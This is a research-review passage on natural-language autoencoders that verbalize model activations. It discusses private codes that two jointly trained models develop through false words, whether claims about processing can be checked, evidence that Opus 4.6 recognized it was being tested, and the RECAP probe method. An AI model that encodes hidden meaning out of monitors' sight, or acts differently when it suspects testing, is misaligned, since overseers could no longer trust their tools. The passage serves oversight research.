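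These results can be reconciled with Anthropic's finding that deleting true claims makes the reconstruction worse, because the reconstructor can depend on a claim's theme and barely be affected by its details. For example, deleting a claim about trademark compliance removes the theme of law and business, while changing "trademark" to "copyright" leaves it in place.

Many of the details may not be in the activation. Dingeto trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from an activation, and they recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the general meaning. A claim can be true of the input without being recoverable from the activation at one token. If the verbalizer has to write several specific snippets about an activation that lacks the details, it will probably fill them with likely ones, which would also explain why it gets themes right more often than details.

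### Tests for hidden codes

An NLA could also fail by developing a private code, in which words mean one thing to the reconstructor and another to a human reader. A code that depends on particular words or their order should stop working when someone rewrites the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. The FVE fell more when they shortened the descriptions to two or three sentences or removed contradictory claims, but those changes also take out information.

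Denamganaï had a model outside the NLA rewrite the descriptions while keeping their meaning. A typical rewrite moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% as far as replacing the text with a description of another conversation did. Shuffling the individual words moved it 15.2% as far, which is unsurprising because word order carries meaning in English. About 5% of the rewrites moved it more than 25% as far, and nothing in their wording distinguished them from the rest.

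So there was little sign of a code in the wording. But rewriting preserves the claims, so it can't detect a code made of false claims. If the verbalizer writes "silk" whenever a story is about salt, a paraphrase or a French translation will still mention silk, and the reconstructor can still infer that the story was about salt.

Dingeto found codes of this sort in small artificial experiments. The texts were stories and market scenes made by filling in a template, so the truth of every claim was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on some false words. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen that verbalizer's output. In the template slots with codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, but its dependence on true claims remained. The false words were therefore a convention that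 the two models had developed while training together.

These experiments show that the ordinary training method can produce such codes. They used toy NLAs and a very limited vocabulary, so they aren't evidence that the released NLAs have them. A new reconstructor is a better test for these codes than a paraphrase, because it hasn't learned them.

### Claims about what the model is doing

All of this evidence concerns claims that researchers can compare with a text. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction is an even weaker test of claims about processing. In their example, a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this is the model deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the activation, in which case removing the part about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false purpose, would not change the score.

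"The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first suggests how a model gets from Dallas to Austin. If a reconstructor recovers only the reference to Texas, both phrases will get the same score, so we can't tell from the score which one describes the model's reasoning.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description of processing can raise the score by moving the rebuilt activation closer to the real one, whether or not the description is true. They interpret Anthropic's deletion results in the same way. False claims related to the passage helped more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score measured closeness to the right region rather than truth. Anthropic also deleted only claims about the input, not claims about processing.

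They apply this argument to the evidence that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They accept that Opus has some internal state that differs between tests and ordinary use, because the NLA's references to testing mostly changed as expected in Anthropic's checks. But that state might represent an artificial prompt or the format of a benchmark, and the verbalizer's description of it as a belief about being tested might be wrong.

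One of those checks, pushing Opus's activations toward or away from a testing direction, weakens this alternative somewhat. The researchers found the direction by comparing activations from two matched prompts, only one of which said the model was being tested. The direction should therefore represent testing more than exam format. But in an ordinary evaluation, the verbalizer might still use the same words for an activation that represents the format.

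One experiment provides a stronger answer to the general argument. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description, and pushing the activation to match, led Opus to give more odd numbers, as one would predict from the meaning of the edit. There would have been little reason to expect this if the description had only located the activation and been wrong about its role.

Šekrst and Geld reply that the push may work like a sentence in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. If so, the result shows that the state affects Opus's choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain answers. This objection is fair, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the reward influenced the answer, because the experiment is good evidence that it did. The distinction matters more for suspicion of being tested, because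 a model that merely recognizes an exam format may behave as usual.

The two sides largely agree about how to use NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses and recommend checking them with other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are hardest for hidden goals and strategic deception, which are the cases where people most want to use NLAs. They propose three rules:

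- Test at least a sample of the claims about processing by changing the model's internal state.
- Report these claims separately from the words that identify the activation.
- Report the error rate on claims about the input, and demand more evidence when a mistake would be more costly.

One proposal is to treat the verbalizer's error rate on claims about the input as a minimum estimate of its error rate on claims about processing. That is a prudent assumption, but nobody has shown that the verbalizer makes at least as many mistakes about processing as about the input.

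One proposed test is to edit a single claim and check whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the claim remains unverified. If it does, researchers can push the model in the direction of the change and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. The results from Dingeto and Denamganaï suggest that many single edits would change the rebuilt activation too little for this test to work. In the rabbit experiment, the researchers replaced every mention of the rabbit and the carrots, not just one.

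### Making the model easier to check

Dingeto first tried to improve NLAs while keeping the reconstruction test. Rewarding a verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on raised its score, but only because the verbalizer merged and rearranged sentences. An independent check of individual claims found no improvement. Training the target model to make its activations closer to their reconstructions was worse, because it erased information that probes could previously read.

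Dingeto's proposal, called RECAP, also trains the target model, but toward known facts about the input. During training, simple classifiers read the model's activations and predict chosen information, such as whether certain words occurred in the recent text. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, $h(\theta)$ for its activation and $y$ for the correct information, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{text}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal L_{\text{read}}\big(h(\theta),\,y\big)$$

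The first term is the usual loss for predicting text. The second is high when the classifiers can't recover the chosen information, and $w$ sets its weight. After training, new probes check whether the information is easy to read, because the model may have learned to encode it in a way that only the original classifiers can read.

In the artificial stories, new probes recovered all the chosen information. New verbalizers stated it correctly almost every time, and no run produced private codes. The model's prediction loss rose by only 0.001.

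Dingeto then tried RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Of the words a verbalizer said were in the text, 6% were actually there for the standard model and 44% for the RECAP model. When a probe scored one true and one false claim from the verbalizer, it gave the true claim the higher score 82% of the time for the standard model and 96% for the RECAP model. Probes could therefore check the claims a verbalizer makes.

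A probe also has an advantage if someone deliberately edits a description, because it can check the claim against the activation, which the edit can't affect. Dingeto replaced a true word with a false one, choosing the edit that kept the reconstruction score as high as possible. This removed about 87% of the drop in the score that the false word would otherwise have caused. The probe for the RECAP model still scored true words above false ones 95% of the time, while the probe for the standard model did no better than chance.

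RECAP covers only information that somebody chooses in advance. For other words, its probes were no better than those for the standard model. Making 64 words readable raised the prediction loss by about 0.01, which could have been due to chance, but making 512 words readable raised it by 0.14 to 0.20. The information also became harder to read within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stayed in use. Dingeto has not tested the method on large models.

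RECAP also doesn't solve the problem with claims about processing. When Dingeto changed the chosen information inside the model, the model's behavior hardly changed, so a word that a probe can read may have little effect on the model's answer.
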